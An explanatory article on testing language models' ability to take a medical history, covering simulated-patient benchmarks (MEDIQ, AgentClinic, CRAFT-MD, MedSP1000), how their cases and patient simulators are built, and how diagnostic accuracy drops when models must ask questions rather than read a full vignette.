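# Testing whether AI models take a medical history: simulated patients and the scoring of information gathering

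## Taking a history, and why a complete record cannot test it

History-taking is the part of a medical consultation in which a clinician questions a patient about symptoms, past illness, medicines, family and habits to reach a decision. Researchers now test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it. In the usual interactive test, the model being tested, called the doctor model, questions a simulated patient, a second model that answers as the patient would, using a case hidden from the doctor model. Most medical tests of language models are still full-record tests, in which the model sees the whole case before it answers. The case is usually presented as a vignette, a short written summary containing all the relevant findings.

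An invented patient, a 45-year-old man, says, "I've had chest pain since yesterday." A doctor who questioned him could learn ten more things. The pain is sharp, gets worse when he lies flat, and eases when he leans forward. He had a cold a week ago. He has no breathlessness or leg swelling, his father had a heart attack, he smokes, he takes no medicines, and he drives for a living. The diagnosis is acute pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and the first four facts point to it. Diagnosing him is fairly easy for a model that reads all of this at once, but a model that has only his opening sentence must work out what to ask.

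### From complaint to diagnosis

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the US National Academies, describes diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis and repeat. The history normally comes first. It covers the patient's current concern, past medical history, family history, social history (such as habits and work), and medicines and supplements. In the chest pain case, the character of the pain is part of the current concern, the father's heart attack is family history, and the smoking and driving are social history.

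The opening complaint already suggests possible diagnoses. For chest pain in a man of 45, they include a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, pericarditis, a strained muscle and acid reflux. Doctors call this list a differential diagnosis, and they ask follow-up questions to shorten it. Pain that eases on leaning forward is typical of pericarditis and unusual in a heart attack, so this one answer makes pericarditis more likely and a heart attack less likely. When one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one explains all the findings. The clinician also keeps judging whether there is enough information, which, as the National Academies point out, does not require certainty. Doctors need only reduce the uncertainty enough to choose the next step well. Settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it is an error that doctors call premature closure.

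*Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) reviews thirty years of psychological research on how doctors decide what to ask. In difficult cases, doctors form a few hypotheses early and then look for the further findings that each one predicts. In familiar cases, experts often recognise the pattern without explicitly testing hypotheses. Both habits can lead to errors. A doctor can become committed to an early hypothesis and find it hard to start again. People also give more weight to the facts that come last, although under Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the same facts lead to the same conclusion in any order. A doctor taking a history sets that order by choosing the questions, whereas in a vignette the author has already set it.

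### How often the history gives the diagnosis

Medical teachers like to say that the history alone yields 80% of diagnoses. The figure seems to go back to Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*. Physicians in a weekly general medical clinic wrote down the family doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter, then their own diagnosis after taking the history and again after examining the patient. Each time they could name up to three possibilities and divided ten points of confidence among them. Two months later the researchers compared these entries with the diagnosis in the case record. They excluded 40 patients whose family doctors had already found high blood pressure, leaving 80. In 66 of these, the diagnosis after letter and history agreed with the final one. The physical examination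 was useful in seven patients, and laboratory tests changed the diagnosis in another seven.

When the history did not lead to a diagnosis, the later steps seldom did. For eight patients, the physicians could write little more than "don't know" after the history. Examination led to a diagnosis in two of these cases and laboratory tests in one. The other five still had no definite organic cause at the two-month review.

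Others have made the same count, and *A History of Patient History-Taking* (Zander, 2022) collects their results. In 1947 Robert Platt reported correct diagnoses from the history in 74 of 100 of his own patients, though six were only "substantially correct". Gerald Sandler found in 1980 that the history was decisive in 56% of 630 patients, with wide variation by complaint. The figure was 61 of 80 in a 1992 replication in Salt Lake City and 88% of 115 in a neuro-ophthalmology clinic. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (Roshan and Rao, 2000) reported 77 of 98. The doctors' confidence in the correct diagnosis in that study rose from 6.4 out of ten after the history to 9.8 after the tests, so the examination and tests did much to confirm what the history had suggested.

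Zander's average over the six studies is 75.9%, but it gives Sandler's study of 630 patients the same weight as Platt's study of 100. Weighting every patient equally lowers the share to about two thirds. The share is much lower outside the clinic. HealthExec's *AIM: Clinical methods, not CT, most valuable in ED* summarises a study by Liza Paley and colleagues of 442 adults admitted through an emergency department in Israel. The history alone was the key element in about 20% of cases, the history with the physical examination in another 40%, and the history with basic tests in 33%. Hampton and colleagues had warned against extending their result beyond non-urgent patients referred by a family doctor.

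The referral is an important qualification. Cooke (2012) noted in *A is for aphorism* that in 37 of Hampton's 80 patients the final diagnosis was the same as the referring doctor's, and suggested that the saying could as well have been that half the diagnosis is in the referral letter. The doctor who wrote that letter had already questioned the patient and decided what mattered. The 66 successes also depended on physicians who knew what to ask. They show that the decisive facts could be obtained, but not that the patients would have volunteered them.

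### The questions behind a vignette

A vignette is even more selective than a referral letter, because its author knows the answer. NCCPA's *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020), from the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, tells authors to leave out irrelevant information that may mislead the examinee. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) lists excessive or irrelevant detail among the pitfalls. This is sound advice for a fair test of knowledge. An author who applied it to the chest pain case would drop the driving job, and might also drop the smoking and the father's heart attack, since they point toward the wrong diagnosis. That would leave the sharp pain, the effect of posture and the recent cold, which together come close to defining pericarditis.

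Nendaz, Raetzo and colleagues (2000), in *Teaching Diagnostic Skills*, measured how much this editing helps human readers. They used two real patient files, one of them from a 26-year-old man coughing up blood. His vignette included a ten-kilogram weight loss, nodules in both lungs on a chest X-ray, and moderately asymmetrical testicles. He had testicular cancer that had spread to the lungs. Anyone who knew the disease could make the diagnosis after reading about the asymmetry, but someone first had to think of examining the testicles of a man with a cough. Of the 155 students and doctors who took part, 64 read a vignette. The other 91 got only the complaint and asked for further information in writing, one item at a time, while an investigator answered from the patient's chart.

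| Group | Correct with the vignette | Correct with the complaint only |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 8 of 22 (36%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Residents | 17 of 21 (81%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| General internists | 21 of 21 (100%) | 23 of 39 (59%) |
| All | 46 of 64 (72%) | 40 of 91 (44%) |

The people who had to ask collected more findings than the vignettes contained, on average 19 against 12 for the first case and 22 against 11 for the second, but they missed some of the critical ones. On average they obtained 2.3 of the 3 critical findings in the first case and 2.4 of the 5 in the second, and those who reached the right diagnosis had obtained more of them. The experiment used only two cases and tested whoever attended teaching sessions. Some internists also sent the patient to hospital or to a specialist without naming a disease, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer, so the gap for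 internists is probably too wide. It would take many such answers to close it, however, and the data on critical findings point to the same cause.

Language models lose accuracy in conversation as well. In 2025, Harvard Medical School reported this drop in four models that did well on exam-style questions. Shreya Johri, who co-led the study, said the problem with exam questions is that they are written as if all the relevant information arrives clearly and concisely, often in medical terms that simplify the diagnosis.

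### Three abilities

An interactive test requires the doctor model to do three things well. It has to choose the next question. For the man with chest pain, "Does anything make it better or worse?" will bring out more than "What is your job?" The model also has to recognise when it has enough information. If it stops after learning that he smokes and that his father had a heart attack, it will probably settle on the wrong disease, and if it is still asking about his work after the first four facts are in, it is wasting his time. Finally, it has to draw the right conclusion from what it has gathered. A full-record test measures only this last ability, because whoever wrote the record has already asked the questions and decided when to stop. The final diagnosis in an interactive test depends on all three abilities, so a wrong answer alone does not show which one failed.

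Doctors can be good at gathering information and poor at interpreting it, or the reverse. *Information Gathering and Integration as Sources of Error in Diagnostic Decision Making* (Gruppen, Wolf and Billi, 1991) compared physicians who had to gather a limited amount of information before deciding with physicians who received all of it. The physicians frequently failed to pick the most informative items, but their diagnoses agreed substantially with what formal procedures gave for the same data, so they reasoned from the facts better than they chose them. Elstein and Schwarz note that a clinician can collect data thoroughly and misread them, or collect very little and read it correctly, which is one reason a checklist of expected questions can misjudge an expert. Language models may not divide their errors as doctors do. A high score on vignettes doesn't show whether they do, because vignettes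 don't test which questions a model asks or when it stops asking.

### The problem stated formally

Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIQ*, gave the task a compact notation. The patient holds a set of facts K. The doctor model starts with a small part of it, K₀, typically age, sex and the main complaint. The decision requires a subset K* of K. At turn t the model has the facts Kₜ₋₁ and asks a question qₜ. The patient's reply rₜ consists of facts from K, and the model adds them to what it has:

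Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ ∪ rₜ

The model should go on asking until it has K*, and then decide.

For the man with chest pain, K₀ is his age, his sex and the sentence about chest pain. K contains these and the ten hidden facts, and K* consists of K₀ and the first four hidden facts. If the model asks whether anything makes the pain better or worse, the reply adds two facts, about lying flat and leaning forward. A question about recent illness adds the cold, and a request to describe the pain adds that it is sharp, so the model has K* after three questions. A question about his job would have enlarged Kₜ without bringing the model closer to K*. In a full-record test K₀ equals K, and in a tightly edited vignette K₀ is hardly larger than K*. In both cases the model doesn't have to choose questions or decide when to stop.

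Li and colleagues write the goal as Kₜ = K*, but a doctor who has asked one unnecessary question knows more than K*, so the condition should be that Kₜ contains K*. A harder problem is that K* depends on the decision. Four facts are enough to name pericarditis as the most likely diagnosis, but a doctor who must first rule out a heart attack will also want to know about the smoking and the father, and will probably want an electrocardiogram, which questioning can't provide. Two good doctors may also reach the same answer from different facts. In MEDIQ, a multiple-choice question fixes the decision, and the patient's record is sufficient for it by construction. In Hampton's clinic, the history was not sufficient for 14 of 80 patients.

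People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot leave things out, since a typical patient does not know which details matter. Li and colleagues found that the models they tested in 2024 always answered anyway and never asked for more information unless the prompt offered that option. A confident answer to an incomplete account can do harm. The man with chest pain, for example, may stay at home when he needs to see a doctor that day.

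Medical schools faced the same testing problem long before chatbots existed. *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, a literature review, credits Howard Barrows of the University of Southern California with introducing the "programmed patient", a healthy person trained to portray a case, in 1963. Barrows, a neurologist, published the method in 1964 and used it to examine students on typical neurological syndromes. Educators now call the person a standardized patient if they portray the case the same way to every examinee. *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients*, a German position paper, reserves that term for examinations and uses "simulated patient" for anyone who plays a patient. In work on AI, a simulated patient is normally a language model. In 1975 Ronald Harden and colleagues in Scotland described what became the objective structured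 clinical examination (OSCE). Students moved through a series of five-minute stations, some with a simulated patient to question, and examiners marked them against a checklist agreed in advance. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*, call such cases a natural foundation for testing language models because they are interactive, the same for every examinee, and come with expert scoring criteria. However, trained actors and expert examiners are expensive. Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPI*, argue that evaluations with human patients can be little more than occasional audits, too slow for developers who change a model or its prompt every few days. They therefore used a language model as the patient too.

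## How a simulated-patient test is built

A simulated-patient test starts from a written case with a known answer. The test's builders hide the answer, divide the rest of the case among the models that play the patient and other roles, and set the rules for the doctor model's questions. Their choices at each step affect how hard the test is and what a score means.

### Where the cases come from

Exam questions are the easiest starting point because each one already contains a patient description, a question and a correct answer. Li and colleagues built MEDIQ from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and CRAFT-MD, a set of 140 skin cases, 100 from an online question bank and 40 written by clinicians. The team knew of no other sets that described patients fully enough to support a diagnosis, since most medical question sets test knowledge of facts. A model may also have been trained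 on the exam questions, in which case a few details can be enough for it to recall the answer.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) also used MedQA, and added 120 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the records of 200 hospital patients from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised hospital data. The test needs a single correct answer, so the researchers excluded the patients who had several diagnoses at once, about 34,000 of the 40,000 in the database. They used the first 200 of the roughly 6,000 who had only one.

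*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built its simulated patients from 437 adults in MIMIC-III, an older database of intensive-care records. More than half of the items of information about these patients came from written notes, which contain the gaps and shorthand that exam authors remove. But intensive-care records describe what the staff observed and did, and some of these patients were probably too ill to hold a conversation, so the test's consultations are reconstructions.

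Cases written for standardized patients come closest to what a test needs, because their writers expected someone to ask questions. A script for an actor would probably include the chest pain patient's job, in case a student asks. Liang and colleagues built a test called MedSP1000 from cases in MedEdPORTAL, an open collection of peer-reviewed teaching materials. They searched for "simulation case" and "standardized patient" and found 1,073 articles with 22,244 attached files. They dropped 56 articles that depended on images, sound or video. Codex, an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then judged 613 of the remaining 1,017 suitable for a simulation in text. These 613 articles yielded 1,638 cases, because many held more than one encounter.

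### Hiding the diagnosis

Patient information can give away the diagnosis even after the line naming the disease is deleted. In *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested seven doctor models on 50 real hospital cases and 150 exam cases. They found that the patient information in the hospital cases stated the diagnosis outright, whereas the models had to infer it in the exam cases. All seven models scored higher on the hospital cases. GPT-4, for example, got 64% of the hospital cases right and 53% of the exam cases. Some of that difference may come from the doctor models reaching the sentence that states the diagnosis.

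Schmidgall and colleagues sort each case into a form with separate sections. The doctor model gets a one-sentence objective, the patient model gets the history, symptoms and habits, and another model gets the examination findings and test results. Only the judge model gets the correct diagnosis. GPT-4 filled in the forms and people checked them. The patient model's instructions also forbid it to name its disease, although it isn't told the disease and could only guess.

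Liang and colleagues used a more laborious method that is easier to check. For each case, Codex made four complete copies of the source text: one for the doctor model, one for the patient, one for an "environment controller" that returns test results, and one for the judge. It then deleted from each copy whatever that role must not see. Since Codex did not paraphrase, a reviewer can trace the remaining sentences to the original teaching material. In a second pass, Codex deleted anything in the doctor model's copy that matched the meaning of an item on the scoring sheet, even if the wording differed. For example, if the scoring sheet for the chest pain case included "asks whether posture affects the pain", the doctor model's copy could not mention posture.

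Twelve clinicians then reviewed 100 of the finished cases, with two reviewing each case. They rated the cases 4.78 out of 5 on average and corrected the errors they found. Clinicians did not correct the other 1,538 cases, so any mistakes that Codex missed are still in them. GPT-5.5 was also the best of the seven doctor models tested later. Copying and deleting text left little room for its own phrasing to enter the cases, but it did decide which articles were suitable.

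### Splitting the record into facts

MEDIQ splits what remains into atomic facts. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the record and asked for a list of independent statements, each the smallest unit of information that makes sense alone. In one of their examples, the record of a 40-year-old woman who sleeps badly and has lost interest in her work becomes ten facts, including that she is not on any medications and that she has lost 4 kg in the last few weeks.

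A patient's record does not always divide neatly into separate facts. One of the ten facts is that she is increasingly irritable and feels increasingly hopeless, so a question about irritability also brings out hopelessness, which matters more for a diagnosis of depression. The fact about her weight leaves out the reason given in the record, her poor appetite. The effect of posture on the man's chest pain could be counted as one fact or two, so a single question about it could bring out either one fact of nine or two of ten.

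Other builders keep more structure. Niu and colleagues store their patients as a graph of 9,682 items, such as symptoms and medicines, connected by 19,752 links. Schmidgall and colleagues leave the text under each heading of their form unchanged, and the patient model reads all the sections at once.

### Dividing the facts between patient and examiner

AgentClinic uses a separate model, the measurement agent, to hold the physical examination findings and test results, because a patient could not report something like an electrocardiogram reading. The measurement agent releases this information when the doctor model orders the test by name.

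One of AgentClinic's sample cases shows why the division matters. The patient is also a 45-year-old man with chest pain. He felt a sudden tightness while walking his dog, and it improves when he sits down. He is short of breath, he smokes, and he has not been ill recently. His electrocardiogram is normal, but a blood test for clotting, the D-dimer, is raised, and a CT scan shows a clot in the lung. Questioning alone would leave several diagnoses open. The scan result that shows the clot is in the measurement agent's file, so a doctor model that never orders the scan has to guess.

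In MEDIQ, the patient holds the whole record, and the doctor model may ask it for examination and test results just as it asks about symptoms. Liao and colleagues also do without an examiner, because they set their test in an online consultation. They treat advice to have a test as a question, and if the record has the result, the patient replies as though he had gone to hospital and come back with it. In their sample conversation, a patient with a sore on the ear is advised to have a CT scan but reports the findings of an MRI scan, because that was the result in the record.

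In MedSP1000, the environment controller provides the responses from nurses, monitors and laboratories, and moves the case forward in time. When the teaching material has no result for a test, the controller must not invent one. The patient model can also answer as a relative, but only if the patient cannot talk and the material mentions that relative. For example, a daughter mentioned in the material can answer for a man who lost his speech after a stroke.

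### The opening, the permitted actions and the limit

The doctor model then needs some information to start from. In MEDIQ it gets the patient's age, sex and main complaint. In AgentClinic it gets an instruction such as to evaluate a patient with "chest pain, palpitations, and shortness of breath", which gives three symptoms before the first question. Liao and colleagues have the doctor model greet the patient, who replies with the complaint in his own words. The amount of information in the opening considerably affects how much the doctor model has to find out by asking. If the patient says only "I've had chest pain since yesterday", the doctor model still has to ask about breathlessness, which AgentClinic's opening mentions.

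At each turn in MEDIQ, the doctor model either asks one short question or picks an answer. In AgentClinic it can also order a test. Liang and colleagues require a reply in three parts: what the doctor says, what the doctor does, and whether this stage of the case is finished. They instruct the model to stop asking about the history once it has grounds to examine or treat. This suits emergencies, which are common in their material, but it could lead a model to cut a history short.

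Most builders also limit the length of the conversation. AgentClinic allows 20 interactions, and ordering a test uses one up. Schmidgall and colleagues varied the limit with GPT-4 as the doctor on the MedQA cases. GPT-4 diagnosed 25% of cases correctly with 10 interactions, 38% with 15, 52% with 20, 48% with 25 and 43% with 30. At the low limits, it sometimes ran out of turns before giving a diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval around the 52% runs from 44% to 58%, so the decline beyond 20 may be partly chance, but the gap between 10 and 20 is too large to be chance. An accuracy figure from such a test therefore means little without its turn limit. MedSP1000 has no limit, and a case ends when the doctor model declares the last stage in the teaching material finished.

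### Judging the diagnosis

When the doctor model has to choose from a list, a program can mark the answer. MEDIQ keeps the multiple-choice options of the original exam questions. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 invent four similar diseases as wrong answers for each hospital case. Marking is then exact, but the options give the model clues. With no patient information, GPT-3.5 chose the right option for 36.7% of MEDIQ's questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. For the man with chest pain, seeing acute pericarditis in the list could lead a model to ask about posture when it otherwise might not have.

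AgentClinic has no list of diagnoses to choose from, so the doctor model writes its diagnosis in its own words and a judge model compares it with the correct one. The judge has to accept "PE" for pulmonary embolism, and Schmidgall and colleagues also want it to accept "Type 2 Diabetes with possible insulin resistance" for type 2 diabetes. If the doctor model wrote "viral pericarditis" for the man with chest pain, the judge should probably accept it, given his recent cold. "Pericarditis or a heart attack" would be harder to score, because accepting it rewards the model for not deciding, while rejecting it penalizes reasonable caution. In MedSP1000 and AIPatient Arena, the judge also scores the conversation itself.

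### Getting the patient to answer

The builders then have to control how the patient model replies. Li and colleagues compared three designs, all with GPT-3.5 as the patient. In Direct, the model receives the record and the doctor's question and answers freely. In Instruct, it is also told to be truthful, use only the record, draw no inferences, and decline if the record has no answer. In Fact-Select, it receives the numbered list of atomic facts and picks at most two that answer the question.

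| Design | Factuality | Relevance | Share of human comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.9% | 75.5% | 36.1% |
| Instruct | 62.8% | 78.6% | 37.4% |
| Fact-Select | 89.1% | 79.9% | 63.8% |

Factuality is the share of statements in the patient's replies that the record supports. For relevance, the researchers turned each atomic fact into a question and measured how close the patient's reply was in meaning to that fact. In the human comparisons, people chose the better of two designs' replies to the same question, across 500 questions.

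Some of the errors were serious. The Direct patient said it had started insulin the week before, although the patient took no medicines according to the record. When asked about similar past episodes, it answered "Yes" but left out that there had been two in five years. The Instruct patient sometimes failed to stay in role. When asked about bruising, it replied that it was important to ask the patient about bruising.

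The gap in factuality is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the measure favours copying. It counts a statement as supported if a program finds it close enough in meaning to a sentence in the record. Fact-Select repeats such sentences almost word for word, while a bare "Yes" can be true and still match none of them. The human comparisons had a similar bias, since raters were told to mark down yes-or-no answers. Still, the invented insulin was plainly false, and picking from a list makes that kind of error much less likely.

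Fact-Select's replies are accurate but unrealistic, because they describe the patient in the third person, as in "Patient goes to bed early at night but is unable to fall asleep". Li and colleagues also tried a version that selects facts in the same way and then rewrites them in the first person.

AgentClinic is closer to Instruct. The patient model reads its whole file and is instructed to answer in one to three sentences and to mention symptoms only when asked. With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy varied somewhat with the choice of patient model. It was 52% with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, an open model, though these differences are within the margin of error. Schmidgall and colleagues noticed that the GPT-4 patient tended to add details. When a doctor model asked it about recent infections, it mentioned two colds and a stomach bug. A talkative patient makes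 the test easier, which can make results hard to compare across studies.

### Classifying the question first

Liao and colleagues split the simulated patient's task into steps, so that the model writing the reply never has to determine how much to reveal. Their system, which they call a state-aware patient simulator, handles each question as follows.

1. A language model sorts what the doctor said into one of five types: a question about symptoms or history, advice, a demand for some physical action, an unrelated topic, or a conclusion.
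2. If it is a question or advice, the model decides whether it is specific or ambiguous. "Where do you feel uncomfortable?" counts as ambiguous, because it names no body part, symptom or situation.
3. If it is specific, the model searches the record for an answer. If there is one, the question is effective and the model copies out the relevant passage. If there is none, the question is ineffective.
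4. The simulator looks up the rule for that class. An effective question gets the passage, an ineffective one gets a denial or an expression of uncertainty, and an ambiguous one gets a request to be more specific.
5. A language model writes the reply in the first person, using the rule, the conversation so far and the passage, if there is one.

There are ten classes in all, including one for the opening greeting, three for questions and three for advice. The last step is the main protection against revealing details the doctor didn't ask about. When the question is about smoking, the model that writes the reply is given the passage about smoking but not the one about posture, so it is unlikely to mention posture by accident.

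The researchers added the rule about ambiguous questions to reward precise ones, after noticing that a doctor model could get more information from the simulated patient by repeating vague questions. The rule makes the test a fairer comparison of models but less like medicine. A human patient asked "Where do you feel uncomfortable?" would point to his chest, and asking an open question early on is ordinary good practice.

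The rule about physical demands has a similar drawback. The simulator responds to them with a reminder that the consultation is online. If a doctor asked the man with chest pain to lean forward and say whether it helped, the simulator would probably give this reminder, even though the answer is in the record. The doctor could get the answer by asking whether leaning forward helps.

### The chest pain case, question by question

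The table shows the course of a test in which a state-aware patient plays the man with chest pain. His record consists of the opening complaint and the ten hidden facts. The doctor model's questions are invented.

| Turn | What the doctor model does | Class | What the patient gives | Hidden facts released so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greets the patient | Initialisation | Chest pain since yesterday | 0 |
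| 2 | Asks whether he feels unwell in any other way | Ambiguous question | A request to be more specific | 0 |
| 3 | Asks what the pain feels like | Effective question | It is sharp | 1 |
| 4 | Asks what makes it better or worse | Effective question | Worse lying flat, eases on leaning forward | 3 |
| 5 | Asks about fever | Ineffective question | "No", or "I'm not sure" | 3 |
| 6 | Asks whether he has been ill recently | Effective question | A cold a week ago | 4 |
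| 7 | Asks about breathlessness and leg swelling | Effective question | He has neither | 6 |
| 8 | Advises an electrocardiogram | Ineffective advice | He agrees to have one, but there is no result | 6 |
| 9 | Diagnoses acute pericarditis | Conclusion | No reply | 6 |

By turn 6 the doctor model has the four facts that point to pericarditis. Turns 6 and 7 also distinguish this man from the patient in AgentClinic, who was breathless and had not been ill. The father's heart attack, the smoking, the medicines and the driving never come up because none of the doctor model's questions cover them.

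The same questions could have drawn different answers under other rules. A Fact-Select patient has no rule against answering vague questions, so at turn 2 it might have mentioned the cold, and the doctor model would have learned a useful fact without asking a specific question. At turn 4, a Direct patient might have said only "Yes", and the doctor model would have needed another turn to find out what helped.

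### When the record has no answer

Asking the man about fever is sensible because pericarditis often causes it, but the written case has no information on whether he had one. Any reply the patient gives is therefore an addition to the case.

If the simulated patient answers "no" to a question the record doesn't cover, its answer creates a finding. When it denies having a fever, for example, the doctor model believes the denial and may think pericarditis a little less likely, though the record doesn't mention fever. The patient does this repeatedly in Liao and colleagues' sample conversation. It denies that the sore has grown or hardened, that water has got into the ear, and that there is any family history of ear disease, although the simulator had classed all these questions as having no answer in the record. Their check on the simulator's honesty looks for negative words in replies to such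 questions, so it counts these denials as honest.

When a case doesn't contain the answer to a question, a simulated patient can say "I don't know" without adding anything false. That is plausible for a cholesterol level, but it can sound odd for something patients usually know, such as whether they have felt feverish. Liang and colleagues have their patient model answer like a real person who doesn't know or can't remember, and forbid it to say that the information is missing from its material.

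When the record doesn't contain an answer, MEDIQ's simulated patient gives a fixed reply saying that it cannot answer the question and asking the doctor model not to repeat it. This keeps the patient from inventing facts, but it also reveals what the record leaves out. A model that gets this reply about fever learns that the case writer did not think fever worth mentioning, which no real patient could tell it.

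The best remedy is a fuller record. The man's ten facts include two negative ones, no breathlessness and no leg swelling, so a patient model that denies those symptoms is reporting the case correctly. If the record included a dozen more facts, the model would have to make up far less. Teaching scripts are better suited to this than exam questions, which have to be short.

### Designs that leave out part of the task

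Some tests avoid these problems by not using a simulated patient. OpenAI's HealthBench gives a model a health conversation, has it write the next reply, and scores that reply against written criteria, which can include whether it asks for missing context. Liang and colleagues took the idea of scoring against written criteria from HealthBench. If the conversation were the man's opening sentence, a model would score well for asking whether the pain changes with posture and badly for telling him to rest. Because the test stops before the man can reply, it cannot show whether the model would have understood his answer, what it would have asked next, or when it would have stopped asking questions.

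The opposite design gives the model the evidence whether or not it asks. The builders might reveal that the pain is sharp, then that it eases when the patient leans forward, then that he had a cold, and ask for a diagnosis after each step. Every model sees the same facts in the same order, so their answers can be compared directly, and the results show how early a model settles on a diagnosis and whether it later revises it. This design doesn't test which questions a model would choose, because a model that would never have asked about posture gets that fact anyway.

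AgentClinic includes a small experiment on whether doctor models do worse when they have to ask for information. Its journal cases come with medical images, which the model either received at the start or had to request. GPT-4 was right in 27.7% of cases when it had the image from the start and 25.4% when it had to ask. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 19.1%, and GPT-4o mini's from 8.0% to 6.1%. These drops of about two points are well within the margin of error for each model. Accuracy could fall considerably more when a model has to ask for a history, because requesting an image is much easier to think of than asking whether leaning forward changes a pain.

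MedSP1000 combines the two approaches. The controller reports changes caused by the illness or the passage of time, such as a fall in blood pressure, without being asked. It reports the result of a test or treatment only if the doctor model has ordered it. If the man with chest pain became faint an hour into his visit, the controller would report this, but the doctor model would still have to order the electrocardiogram.

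## Experiments that give the same case whole or piece by piece

Language models do much better on questions of medical knowledge than on tasks that resemble a doctor's work. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 39 benchmarks in which models reached up to 90% on knowledge questions and about 45% on practice tasks. But these figures come from different cases, and the practice cases may be harder. A paired experiment avoids this problem by testing the same model on the same case twice, once with the whole case provided and once with the model having to ask for the information. The disease and the correct answer stay the same, so a drop in accuracy must come from what information reached the model and how it arrived.

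### Four versions of each case

Johri, Jeong and colleagues, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, published the clearest example, CRAFT-MD, in January 2025. They used 2,000 cases from 12 specialties. Of these, 1,800 were MedQA exam questions about a diagnosis and 100 came from an online question bank. Three dermatologists wrote the other 100 for the study, which made it unlikely that any model had met them in training. The doctor models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. Each model received every case in four formats:

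- Vignette: the model reads the written case.
- Conversation: the model questions a simulated patient, one short question at a time, until it is confident of the diagnosis. Its instructions tell it to cover age, sex, symptoms, past illness, medicines and, if necessary, family history.
- Opening complaint: the model sees only the patient's first reply and has to make a diagnosis without asking anything.
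- Summary: GPT-3.5 rewrites everything the patient said in the conversation as one paragraph, with instructions to add nothing, and the doctor model makes a diagnosis from that.

Suppose a doctor model asked the man with chest pain what the pain feels like, whether he smokes, what his job is and whether heart disease runs in his family. In the summary format, the model would then read that a 45-year-old man has had sharp chest pain since yesterday, that he smokes and drives for a living, and that his father had a heart attack. The summary is as tidy as a vignette, but it leaves out posture and the recent cold because the model never asked about them.

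The researchers tested every format with and without four answer options. In the conversations, the options appeared only after the last question, so the doctor model could not use them to decide what to ask. When there were no options, GPT-4 judged whether the doctor model's answer matched the correct one, and an answer that named several diseases or none scored zero.

| What GPT-4 received | Correct with four options | Correct without options |
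|---|---|---|
| Vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Opening complaint only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Summary of its own conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

All four models did worse in conversation than on the vignettes, with or without answer options, and the pattern was similar in each specialty. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and newer systems have long overtaken all four, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The design is still useful because its four formats make it possible to divide the drop in performance into parts.

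### Splitting the drop

Let V, C and S stand for a model's accuracy on the vignette, in conversation and on the summary. Then

V − C = (S − C) + (V − S)

The conversation and the summary use the same patient replies, so S − C measures the part of the drop caused by the dialogue format, which scatters the details over many turns. V − S is the part that remains after GPT-3.5 has put the replies in order, and it includes the effect of facts that the model never obtained. The table shows both parts for all four models, in percentage points.

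| Model | Drop with options | Format | Remainder | Drop without options | Format | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19.3 | 4.2 | 15.1 | 22.2 | 0.8 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 0.5 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.1 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 15.6 | −1.0 | 16.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 8.8 |

Johri and colleagues suspected that models struggle to combine details from a dialogue because most of their training cases look like vignettes. The split only partly supports this. With options, the format accounts for about a fifth of the drop in three models and two fifths in Mistral. Without options, it accounts for very little, and Mistral did slightly worse on the summaries than in conversation. The gain with options may instead come from fewer refusals. The doctor model refused to choose an option after some conversations that had brought out too little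 information, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. It may have refused less often when given a summary that looked like an exam question.

The remainder also has more than one cause. Vignettes use medical terms, which the simulated patient mostly avoided. GPT-3.5 may also have lost details when it wrote the summaries, because it saw only the patient's side of the conversation. In one sample conversation, the doctor model asks a man with a rash about contact with new substances, and he replies, "No, I've just been in the hospital." Without the question, a reader cannot tell what he denied. Such omissions lower S, so the loss from the format is probably somewhat larger than the table suggests and the remainder somewhat smaller.

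The opening-complaint format shows how much accuracy a model gains by asking questions. With options, GPT-4 scored 52.0% before it asked anything, 62.7% after its conversations and 82.0% when given the full vignette, so its questions recovered 10.7 of a possible 30 points. Without options they recovered 13.1 of 35.3, again just over a third. Among the weaker models, LLaMA-2 gained only 1.5 points with options, and Mistral lost 2.2. Newer systems seem to use follow-up answers more reliably. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested gained accuracy between the opening information and the follow-up stage.

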